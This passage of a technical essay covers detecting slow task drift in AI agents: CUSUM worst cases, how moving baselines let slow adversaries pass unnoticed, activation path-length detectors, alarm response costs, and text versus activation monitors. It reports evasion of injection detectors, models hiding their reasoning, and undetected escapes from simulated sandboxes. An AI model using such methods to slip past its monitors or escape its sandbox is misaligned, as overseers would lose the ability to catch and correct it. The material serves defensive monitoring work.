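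A long delay matters less if the agent has barely moved. Ramtin and colleagues therefore multiply the shift by the delay to get a total displacement. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations that lasts 20 steps has a total of 10. The alarm soon stops a large shift, and a tiny one adds up to little, so the total peaks somewhere in between. Ramtin and colleagues show that this peak grows with the square root of the average run length, and their formulas put it at about

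0.77 × √(average run length).

The table compares this worst case with the delay for an ordinary, abrupt shift of one standard deviation.

| Average run length (steps) | On-task runs of 200 steps with a false alarm | Delay for a shift of 1 (steps) | Worst total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.7% | 12 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 15 | 77 |
| 40,000 | 0.5% | 18 | 154 |

Accepting false alarms four times as often halves the worst case but saves only about three steps on an abrupt shift. An operator who worries mainly about sudden redirection can therefore set a strict threshold with little added delay, but that threshold makes the worst case under slow drift much worse. A different detection rule would not lower these figures, because CUSUM with the true distributions already has the shortest possible worst-case delay for each shift.

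Agents produce readings in discrete steps. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove the same square-root law for this setting when readings follow a normal or an exponential distribution and the average run length becomes large. For normal readings, the law also holds when the adversary changes the spread of the readings instead of the mean.

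The square-root growth assumes that harm is proportional to the shift. If harm grew with the square root of the shift, so that small departures did relatively more damage, the 2026 paper's general result implies that the worst case would grow with the average run length to the power 0.75. Accepting false alarms four times as often would then cut the worst case by almost two thirds. Neither version describes harm done in one step, such as sending a resignation letter. Total displacement is a better measure of harm that accumulates, as in Arike and colleagues' investment simulation.

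### Why a real monitor can promise less

These results assume independent readings, a constant shift and a known on-task distribution. They also assume that the detector is tuned to the true shift, which is unknown in practice because the adversary chooses it. For a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1, with an average run length of 10,000 steps, the standard continuous-time formulas give a worst case of about 290 instead of 77. At 2,500 steps it is about 90, so lowering the threshold cuts a badly tuned monitor's worst case by two thirds, more than the half that the square-root law predicts.

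The theory also assumes a strong adversary, who can set the distribution of the readings exactly. Someone who can only send emails to an agent may have much cruder control over its activations. The worst case therefore limits what the operator can promise, but it is little help in predicting how much drift to expect.

Work on industrial control systems considers an attacker who must never set off the alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calculates how far such an attacker can push a system's estimate of its own state. With suitable tuning, CUSUM allows a smaller lasting deviation than a detector that judges each reading separately. This holds only if old errors fade by themselves; otherwise, the deviation can grow without limit under both detectors. An agent whose early mistakes stay in its context, where it can imitate them, may be closer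 to the case where errors don't fade.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The on-task distribution is especially uncertain in long runs, where readings can change as the context grows even when the agent stays on task. A moving baseline, such as the average of the last 50 readings, adjusts to this change, but it also adjusts to slow drift and so can miss it.

In the earlier example, a probe's score starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.001 per step. The average of the previous 50 readings lags the current score by 25.5 steps, so the gap between them is only 0.0255, however long the run lasts. After 400 steps, the score is 0.4 above a fixed baseline of 0.2. Both gaps are the same whether the score rises because the context is growing or because the agent is gradually leaving its task.

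*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrated both failures in a simulation. Five agents based on GPT-4o mini asked one another questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. The monitor compared the agents' responses to a set of questions, rather than their activations. It reduced the group's state to one number and raised an alarm when that number left a band around its average from a reference period.

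The alarm sounded repeatedly when the reference period was fixed at steps 100 to 300, although no agent was misbehaving. The agents were learning new answers, as an operator would want. In a version where they kept their old answers, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, which is chance level. When the reference period moved to cover the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly inside the band.

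The researchers then made one agent defect from step 400 by replying to some questions with a fixed phrase. The moving baseline clearly caught the defection when it reached its full rate within ten steps, but when it built up over 800 steps, the band moved with it and the number stayed mostly inside. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the abrupt defection and then partly recovered, but after the slow one it declined steadily and settled at a lower level.

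Helm and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times for each condition, replacing the language model with a simple function to save money. With the widest band, alarms during the slow defection were almost as rare as with no defection. These repeats show how often the alarm misses slow change in a simplified system, but they add no evidence about language models.

### What Helm and colleagues prove

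Once a lasting shift fills the whole reference window, a chart that compares each reading with the window's mean and spread is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the shift. The number of steps available to detect the shift is therefore limited to the window's length. Helm and colleagues use this to prove that, for any window length and threshold, enough agents defecting slowly enough can move the group by a given amount while the chance of an alarm stays close to the false-alarm rate. This holds for amounts up to a limit that depends on the system.

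The proof also assumes that on-task readings are independent and keep the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't true in practice or in their own simulation, but they expect the result to extend to readings whose dependence fades with time. They also assume conditions on how strongly defection affects the readings, without deriving them from the agents' behaviour.

Replacing the chart with CUSUM does not solve the problem. With a moving baseline, CUSUM accumulates evidence of the shift only while the shift is entering the window, and with a fixed baseline it still raises the false alarms.

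Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary. They expect a monitor with access to activations to face the same trade-off, but leave the question open. Such a monitor might avoid the trade-off if legitimate learning and defection moved activations in different directions. The group's single summary number could not show that difference.

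How much past data a baseline includes affects how easily an adversary can move it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied intrusion detectors that compare each new item of network traffic with the average of past traffic and then add it to that average. The number of malicious items needed grows in proportion to the distance the attacker wants to move the average if the detector keeps a fixed number of items, but exponentially with that distance if it keeps them all.

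For example, suppose the baseline starts from 100 readings and each accepted reading can lie at most one alarm distance from the average. An agent would need about 500 readings to move a fixed-memory baseline by five alarm distances, but about 14,700 to move one that keeps every reading, which is far more than most agent runs contain. However, the second baseline is also slow to follow legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov show that outside constraints can strictly limit how far the baseline can be moved, for example if the operator stops updating it once false alarms rise.

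Because many runs resemble earlier ones, an agent's operator can instead use earlier runs to set a baseline for each step. If scores in confirmed on-task runs rise by 0.001 per step, the operator can set the baseline at step 400 to 0.6. An adversary in the current run cannot influence this baseline. However, it corrects only for changes that also occurred in earlier runs, so an agent that learns something new may still set off the alarm.

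### Path length in activation space

The studies of baselines measure how far a reading has moved from some reference. In *Latent Adversarial Detection*, Kulkarni (2026) instead measures the total distance the activations travel during a chat in which an attacker builds trust over several messages before making a harmful request. The detector reads one layer's activations at the end of each user message and adds up the distances between consecutive readings to get the path length. If the activations move five units away and then five units back, the path length is 10, although they end where they started.

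The full detector is a set of decision trees that uses the current activations and five measures of movement, including the path length and the size of the latest move. On 797 synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, adding the movement measures raised the share of attack conversations detected from 76.2% to 93.8%, with false alarms in 3.5% of harmless ones. After training on a mixture of synthetic conversations, real chats and an existing set of attacks, the best of four models detected 89.4% of attack conversations on a similar mixture, with false alarms in 2.4% of harmless ones.

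Path length alone is a poor alarm. A simple threshold on it caught 99% to 100% of attacks but also flagged 29% to 62% of harmless conversations, depending on the model. A detector trained on all five movement measures without the activations flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. The activations therefore keep false alarms low, and the movement measures add sensitivity.

The detector also depends heavily on its training data. Detectors trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of harmless real chats. Adding real chats to the training data corrected this, but the detectors still caught only 47% to 71% of attacks in real chats. False alarms also depended on how the training data was labelled. Detectors trained on labels that marked whole conversations as harmful or harmless flagged 50% to 59% of harmless synthetic conversations. With separate labels for harmless, steering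 and openly harmful turns, the rate was 0.5% to 2%.

Kulkarni found that the approach works on four model families, but that a detector trained on one does not carry over to another. Detectors using only the movement measures had an average F1 score of 50% on models they were not trained on, compared with 63% to 73% on the models they were trained on. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. An operator who changes models would need new labelled conversations to retrain the detector.

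The detectors flagged more attacks before the first openly harmful turn when the steering phase was longer. They flagged 22% to 26% of the original synthetic attacks this early, which had about two steering turns each, and 66% to 83% of attacks whose steering phase averaged 6.7 turns. The more gradual attacks gave the detectors more warning because each additional steering turn still moved the activations noticeably. This does not contradict the theory of covert adversaries, which concerns shifts that become smaller as the detector becomes stricter, because the shifts in these attacks did not depend on the detector.

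Path length works less well when an agent drifts in tiny, steady steps. Suppose ordinary noise moves the activations by one unit at each step and drift adds 0.01 units at right angles to it. After 400 steps, the path length is about 400.02 instead of 400, a difference too small for any threshold to detect, but the drift has moved the activations four units from where they started. Distance from the start is therefore a better measure for this kind of drift, while path length may help with attacks that move through several distinct phases.

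Long runs also make detection harder because harmless movement adds to the path too. On real chats of more than 20 user turns, Kulkarni's detectors caught only 31% to 42% of attacks, compared with 53% to 58% in chats of up to ten turns. The study did not test agents, but an agent that reads a new tool result at each of several hundred steps would accumulate far more harmless movement than any of these chats.

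Adversaries can also target the probe directly. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, Jahed and Alouani (2026) used optimised inputs to defeat detectors based on activation deltas, then restored detection by retraining the detectors on such inputs.

### Combining the defences

The most useful protection against slow drift is to compare the agent's current activations with those from the start of the task. TaskTracker does this, using only the user's request as its reference. Helm and colleagues warn that an adversary who is active during the reference period can influence every later comparison. The email agent's monitor should therefore take its reference before the agent opens the first message. The monitor will still raise false alarms if on-task work moves the activations far from the reference, so the operator has to measure that movement in runs confirmed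 to be on task.

If those false alarms make a moving baseline necessary, limiting its total movement keeps some protection against slow drift. Suppose the baseline starts at 0.2 and can rise to at most 0.3, and the alarm sounds when a reading is 0.3 above the baseline. Any reading above 0.6 will then trigger the alarm, however slowly the score rose. Without the limit, a slow enough rise could reach any level undetected. The operator can set the limit from the largest movement in on-task runs, but if on-task work moves the readings as far as real drift does, no limit will separate them.

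Limiting movement per step is weaker. *ConfGuard* (2026) tests such a limit on agents that schedule maintenance from predictions of how long a machine will last. An attacker tries to make the agent order maintenance on a healthy machine. The limit caught an open attacker before any harm in every case and cut the attack's success from 100% to 13.8%. It never caught a covert attacker who was present from the start, though it cut the success rate from 100% to 63.8%. The slow attack left a steady trend in the accepted readings, which a limit on total movement could act on. These tests used machine predictions, not activations.

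Tracking what an agent has done over a whole run can also reveal danger that no single step shows. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses records of tool use to estimate how likely a run is to end in a violation, given what the agent has already accessed. It detected 94.7% of 38 violating runs and flagged 11.8% of 34 safe ones. A monitor that looked for dangerous tools at each step detected 44.7% of the violating runs. The sample is small. The method doesn't read activations, but an activation monitor could keep a similar running record.

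An operator who doesn't know how large the shift will be can run fast and slow detectors together. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, describes running one CUSUM for each candidate shift and sounding the alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. Suppose the operator runs one CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 and another tuned to 0.1, each with an average run length of 20,000 steps. Together they give a false alarm about every 10,000 steps. By the same formulas as before, the worst total displacement is then about 140, about half the 290 for the single CUSUM tuned to 1. The delay for a shift of 1 increases by less than two steps.

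*Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (Halme, Poor and Koivunen, 2026) describes a CUSUM that doesn't need the candidate shifts chosen in advance. It predicts the next reading from several windows of recent data and gives more weight to the windows that have predicted best. Short windows respond quickly after a change, while long ones estimate a small shift more accurately. Setting the threshold to ln(average run length) still guarantees that average run length for any weights that depend only on past readings.

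This method uses its windows to estimate how readings are distributed after a change. It treats the on-task distribution as fixed and known, so it avoids the weakness of a moving baseline but doesn't tolerate legitimate change. Halme and colleagues also assume that readings are independent. An operator could reduce both problems by first subtracting the expected score for each step and then calibrating the threshold on whole recorded runs, but this would not restore the formal guarantee.

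All these methods use readings from the agent, and the readings may not show whether a change is legitimate. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists how to distinguish legitimate goal adaptation from adversarial drift as an open question. Because the user has information the monitor lacks, the software can involve the user when the distance from the start becomes large but stays below the alarm threshold. It can show them what the agent appears to be working on and prompt them to say whether this is still the task. If the user confirms it, the monitor can use the current readings as its new reference. The question must reach the user directly, because an agent that has drifted could describe its work misleadingly.

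Reminding the agent of its task also helps, as in Wang and colleagues' compaction experiment, but unlike confirmation from the user, a reminder gives the monitor no new evidence and so does not justify moving the baseline. Frequent requests for confirmation can lead users to click "yes" every time, and they would then approve drift as readily as sound work.

Shorter runs limit the harm even when the alarm misses the drift. At an average run length of 10,000 steps, a shift of 0.5 takes about 49 steps to detect, so a 40-step run will often end first. By then the total displacement is 20, about a quarter of the worst case for a run without a limit. The benefit disappears if the next run continues from the same point. Menon and colleagues found that agents can inherit drift from a history they take over. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* points out that malicious influence can also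 survive in an agent's stored memory after the interaction that introduced it.

A new run should therefore start from the user's own request. If the agent needs its memory, the software should record where each entry came from and let the operator remove it. The monitor should also keep one summary score per run and apply a slow CUSUM across runs. A shift too small to detect in 40 steps may become clear over 50 runs, provided the operator has not updated the baseline for normal behavior with each new run.

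## Deciding what an alarm should do, and whether activations beat the transcript

An alarm prevents harm only if software or a person acts on it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two broad kinds of response, automated safeguards and human review. For a drift monitor, the options range from logging the alarm to ending the run, and the more disruptive options make sense only if enough alarms are real.

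### What each response costs

Logging an alarm doesn't prevent anything during the run, but it helps people investigate afterwards. A stronger monitor, usually a large language model that reads the transcript, can filter out false alarms before a reviewer sees them. The software can also ask the user whether the agent's current work is still part of the task, hold the agent's next action until a reviewer has looked, or stop the run.

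In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, the monitor raises 1,069 alarms, of which only 70 are real. Suppose a drifted run does $200 of harm if it continues. Redoing a stopped run costs $20, having a reviewer check an alarm costs $5, asking the user costs $1, and running the stronger monitor costs $0.10. The reviewer recognises all real drift. The user and the stronger monitor each recognise 80% of it, and the stronger monitor also passes 5% of the false alarms on to the reviewer. All these figures are invented.

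| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Net saving | False alarms per real one at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | about $0 | $0 | $0 | No practical limit |
| Stronger monitor, then reviewer | $637 | $11,200 | $10,563 | 445 |
| Ask the user | $1,069 | $11,200 | $10,131 | 159 |
| Pause for a reviewer | $5,345 | $14,000 | $8,655 | 39 |
| Stop the run | $21,380 | $14,000 | −$7,380 | 9 |

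This monitor raises about 14 false alarms for each real one, which is too many to justify stopping runs automatically but acceptable for the other responses. If each drifted run does more than about $336 of harm, sending every alarm straight to the reviewer saves more than filtering alarms with the stronger monitor first, because that monitor lets 14 of the 70 drifted runs continue.

The net saving also depends on how good the stronger monitor is. On a labelled set of agent runs, Dubey found that one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. At that detection rate, the net saving in the example falls to about $7,150, less than a reviewer saves alone. But the judge caught every case of goal drift in that set and only 18% of the cases where a tool had returned corrupted content. Dubey's CUSUM monitor, which reads records of the agent's steps rather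 than activations, caught all the corrupted cases. A judge may therefore be a good second check on suspected drift even if it is mediocre at detecting failures in general.

An alarm must also trigger a response before the agent does damage. While the stronger monitor reads the transcript, the software can let the email agent keep opening messages but hold any call that sends or deletes something. An operator can set a low threshold for this temporary hold and a higher one for stopping the run, and calibrate both on recorded runs in which the agent stayed on task.

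### When an accurate warning lowers success

In the cost table, a false alarm wastes a fixed amount of money, but an interruption can also cause a run that would have succeeded to fail. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a critic, a small language model that read the text of an agent's steps rather than its activations, and predicted whether the run would fail rather than whether the agent had drifted. Its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.94. When the critic put the chance of failure above 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or carried out the action and added a warning.

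Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it breaks. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only when p exceeds d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of the failing runs and broke about 56% of the successful ones, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. Rescuing 16 runs and breaking nine out of 150 would give these percentages, so the estimate rests on few cases.

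The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the best of four versions of the intervention in each full test.

| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | −2.3 | −4.4 | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −25.5 | −30.0 | +0.5 |

The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. On HotpotQA and on GAIA, a set of 30 research tasks for general assistants, agents succeeded more often without help, and no version of the intervention improved their results. It hurt MiniMax-M2.1's performance most because it was about 7.3 times as likely to disrupt a run that would have succeeded as to rescue one that would have failed. By the formula, the critic would help this model only if it failed more than 88% of its tasks, but it failed only 36% of those in HotpotQA.

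A better critic would have helped little. A 14-billion-parameter version was no more accurate than the 0.6-billion-parameter one, and Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points, because agents cope badly with corrections partway through a task. They recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks before turning on any intervention. The ALFWorld pilot suggests repeating each task several times, since an agent that rarely succeeds produces few successful runs in which to check whether the intervention causes failures.

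These results apply most directly to responses meant to return an agent to its task, such as a warning or a retry. They are a weaker argument against stopping an agent that is about to forward tax documents to a stranger. That run would fail the benchmark either way, but stopping it would leave the user much better off.

### Stopping doomed runs and repairing failed ones

Stopping a run that will fail saves money without requiring the agent to recover. Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds of their early-round activation probes so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could finish. In six combinations of model and environment, this saved 25% to 60% of the generated tokens. Raising the target to 95% reduced the savings to between 14% and 45%.

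In WebShop, spreading the decision over several rounds saved 54.9% of the tokens for Qwen3-1.7B at the 90% target, while the best single check saved 8.3%. A single early check has to be conservative because the evidence is still weak, and by the time of a late check, the agent has already used many of the tokens.

If stopping runs early saves 60% of the tokens and keeps 90% of the successes, the number of successes per token rises to about 2.3 times what it was. But early failure probes may partly detect difficulty, so the runs they stop that would have succeeded are probably attempts at the hardest tasks. An operator who cares about those tasks should check how many of them still get finished, in addition to the overall share of successes kept.

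Similar savings are possible without reading activations. *BAGEN* (2026) describes a policy that stops a run when the agent estimates that it cannot finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Ruan and colleagues, who also count tokens from successful runs, and *BAGEN* tested much larger models, such as GPT-5.2. Still, a probe meant to save tokens should beat the simple baseline of asking the agent whether it can finish.

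Dubey also tried to repair failing runs. The software returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and restarted it from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, and the method used about one extra model call per run.

In Vasudev and colleagues' terms, 48% of runs failed, and rescuing 45% of those would add about 21.6 points. The actual gain was 21 points, so the repair broke very few successful runs, if any. A likely reason is that Dubey also used exact checks, which recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results and confirmed that it had made every required call. Without the check for missing calls, the exact checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. With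 the missing-call check included, the exact checks caught 96% of failures. The most effective repair message gave the agent only the name of the failed check, so CUSUM alone cannot account for the improvement.

These checks suit tasks with a verifiable answer. An operator can't calculate whether an agent should be summarising emails or resigning on the user's behalf, but can still set an exact rule that requires confirmation for any message to the user's CEO. Operators should add such rules wherever the task allows, and use the statistical alarm for departures the rules don't cover.

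### What activations can add to a full transcript

All the responses described so far can follow an alarm based on either activations or text. In principle, activations contain no information that the complete text lacks, because the agent's network computes them from the text it has processed, using fixed weights. The same text therefore always produces the same activations, apart from small rounding effects.

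Gao states this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If O is everything visible to the monitor, A the activations and Y what the agent will do, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

provided that O includes all the text from which the network computed A. Any rule that uses A could be rewritten as a rule that uses O, by first computing A from O. An ideal reader of the transcript would therefore predict the agent's behaviour at least as well as an ideal reader of its activations.

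Real monitors don't infer everything that a transcript determines. The user's request and the poisoned email together determine how the agent's network responds to them, but an outside monitor would have to run that network to find out exactly. A probe avoids this work by reading the result of a computation that the agent has already done. Similarly, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work that someone who already has them doesn't need to do.

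The argument also fails if the monitor is given less text than the agent. A monitor given the agent's tool calls but not the emails they return won't receive an instruction injected in those emails, but the agent's activations may carry information about it. Operators should therefore check whether the text monitor had the whole context before they conclude that activations add something.

If it did, the advantage of activations has to be that they need less compute, are faster to use or make a monitor easier to train. Extracting them takes far less compute than running a second language model. In Gao's measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, saving one layer's activations added no detectable delay when the model processed one request at a time, and 0.067% when it processed eight together.

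Gao also tested whether activations improve detection in practice. The table compares detection rates in three of the four settings from the threshold study, with each monitor calibrated to a 5% limit on false alarms. The intervals in the last column are 95% confidence intervals.

| Setting | What the text monitor used | Text | Activations | Both | Change from adding activations to text (points) |
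|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Words | 37.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% | +26.5 (15.3 to 42.7) |
| LASR | Words and forecasts by a 14B model | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | +10.6 (7.5 to 13.9) |
| AgentDojo | Words, tool details and forecasts by a 14B model | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% | −2.6 (−7.9 to 0) |

Activations helped most where the text monitor was weakest. In Models Under Pressure, that monitor was a classifier based only on words, and a stronger model given the same text might have removed much of the activations' advantage. In LASR, activations still helped a monitor that included a 14-billion-parameter model's forecasts, which is better evidence of a practical advantage. The three settings involve different tasks, so the pattern is consistent with the information argument but doesn't prove that stronger text monitors caused the smaller gains.

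The results from AgentDojo, the setting closest to task drift, don't support adding activations. The difference there was one of 38 unsafe cases, so a modest benefit is still possible. But at the 10% limit, the text monitor and the combined monitor made identical decisions on all 38, and in cross-validation before the test, the text monitor ranked cases slightly better (an AUROC of 0.902, against 0.888 for the combined monitor). The gains in the other settings also shrank at the 10% limit, to 7.6 points in Models Under Pressure, where the interval included zero, and to 4.1 points in LASR.

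Ruan and colleagues' comparison looks more favourable to activations, because adding behavioural features to their probes didn't improve them. However, those features were only five numbers, and the behavioural predictor didn't use the text the agent wrote. Citing this kind of result, Dubey concedes that activations beat records of an agent's steps when the operator has the model's weights. Many operators reach their model through a company's interface and don't have the weights, so they can only use a text monitor.

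### What deployed systems rely on

Most agent monitoring today uses text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. This works best when the agent writes down the reasoning that matters. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

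The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes this way. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

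AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The test shows a weakness in monitors that read only actions, but it does not show that an activation monitor would have done better.

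The information argument is less useful in practice when the agent does not write down all its reasoning. The full input still determines what the agent does, but a text monitor would have to work out what the agent has computed internally. The harder the problems an agent can solve without writing out its reasoning, the more work a probe could save.

The companies that build these models expect the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to stronger unwritten reasoning, and concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that it has relied on that reasoning so far. The decline may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative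 about its answer. The training improved monitoring on all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less useful. On models they had not altered, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses, so an operator need not choose between them.

Text monitoring still works. AISI judged in May 2026 that existing oversight methods largely worked well for current systems, and noted that developers combine checks on actions and written reasoning with activation probes. Google, for example, has deployed probes that detect cyberattack requests.

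The same concern about unwritten reasoning has made monitoring activations more urgent at Anthropic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company now runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools are more elaborate than a linear probe, so their use in production is not evidence that a probe can detect task drift. For now, an activation alarm for drift is a reasonable basis for holding a risky action while a stronger monitor reads the transcript, but a weak basis for ending the run automatically.
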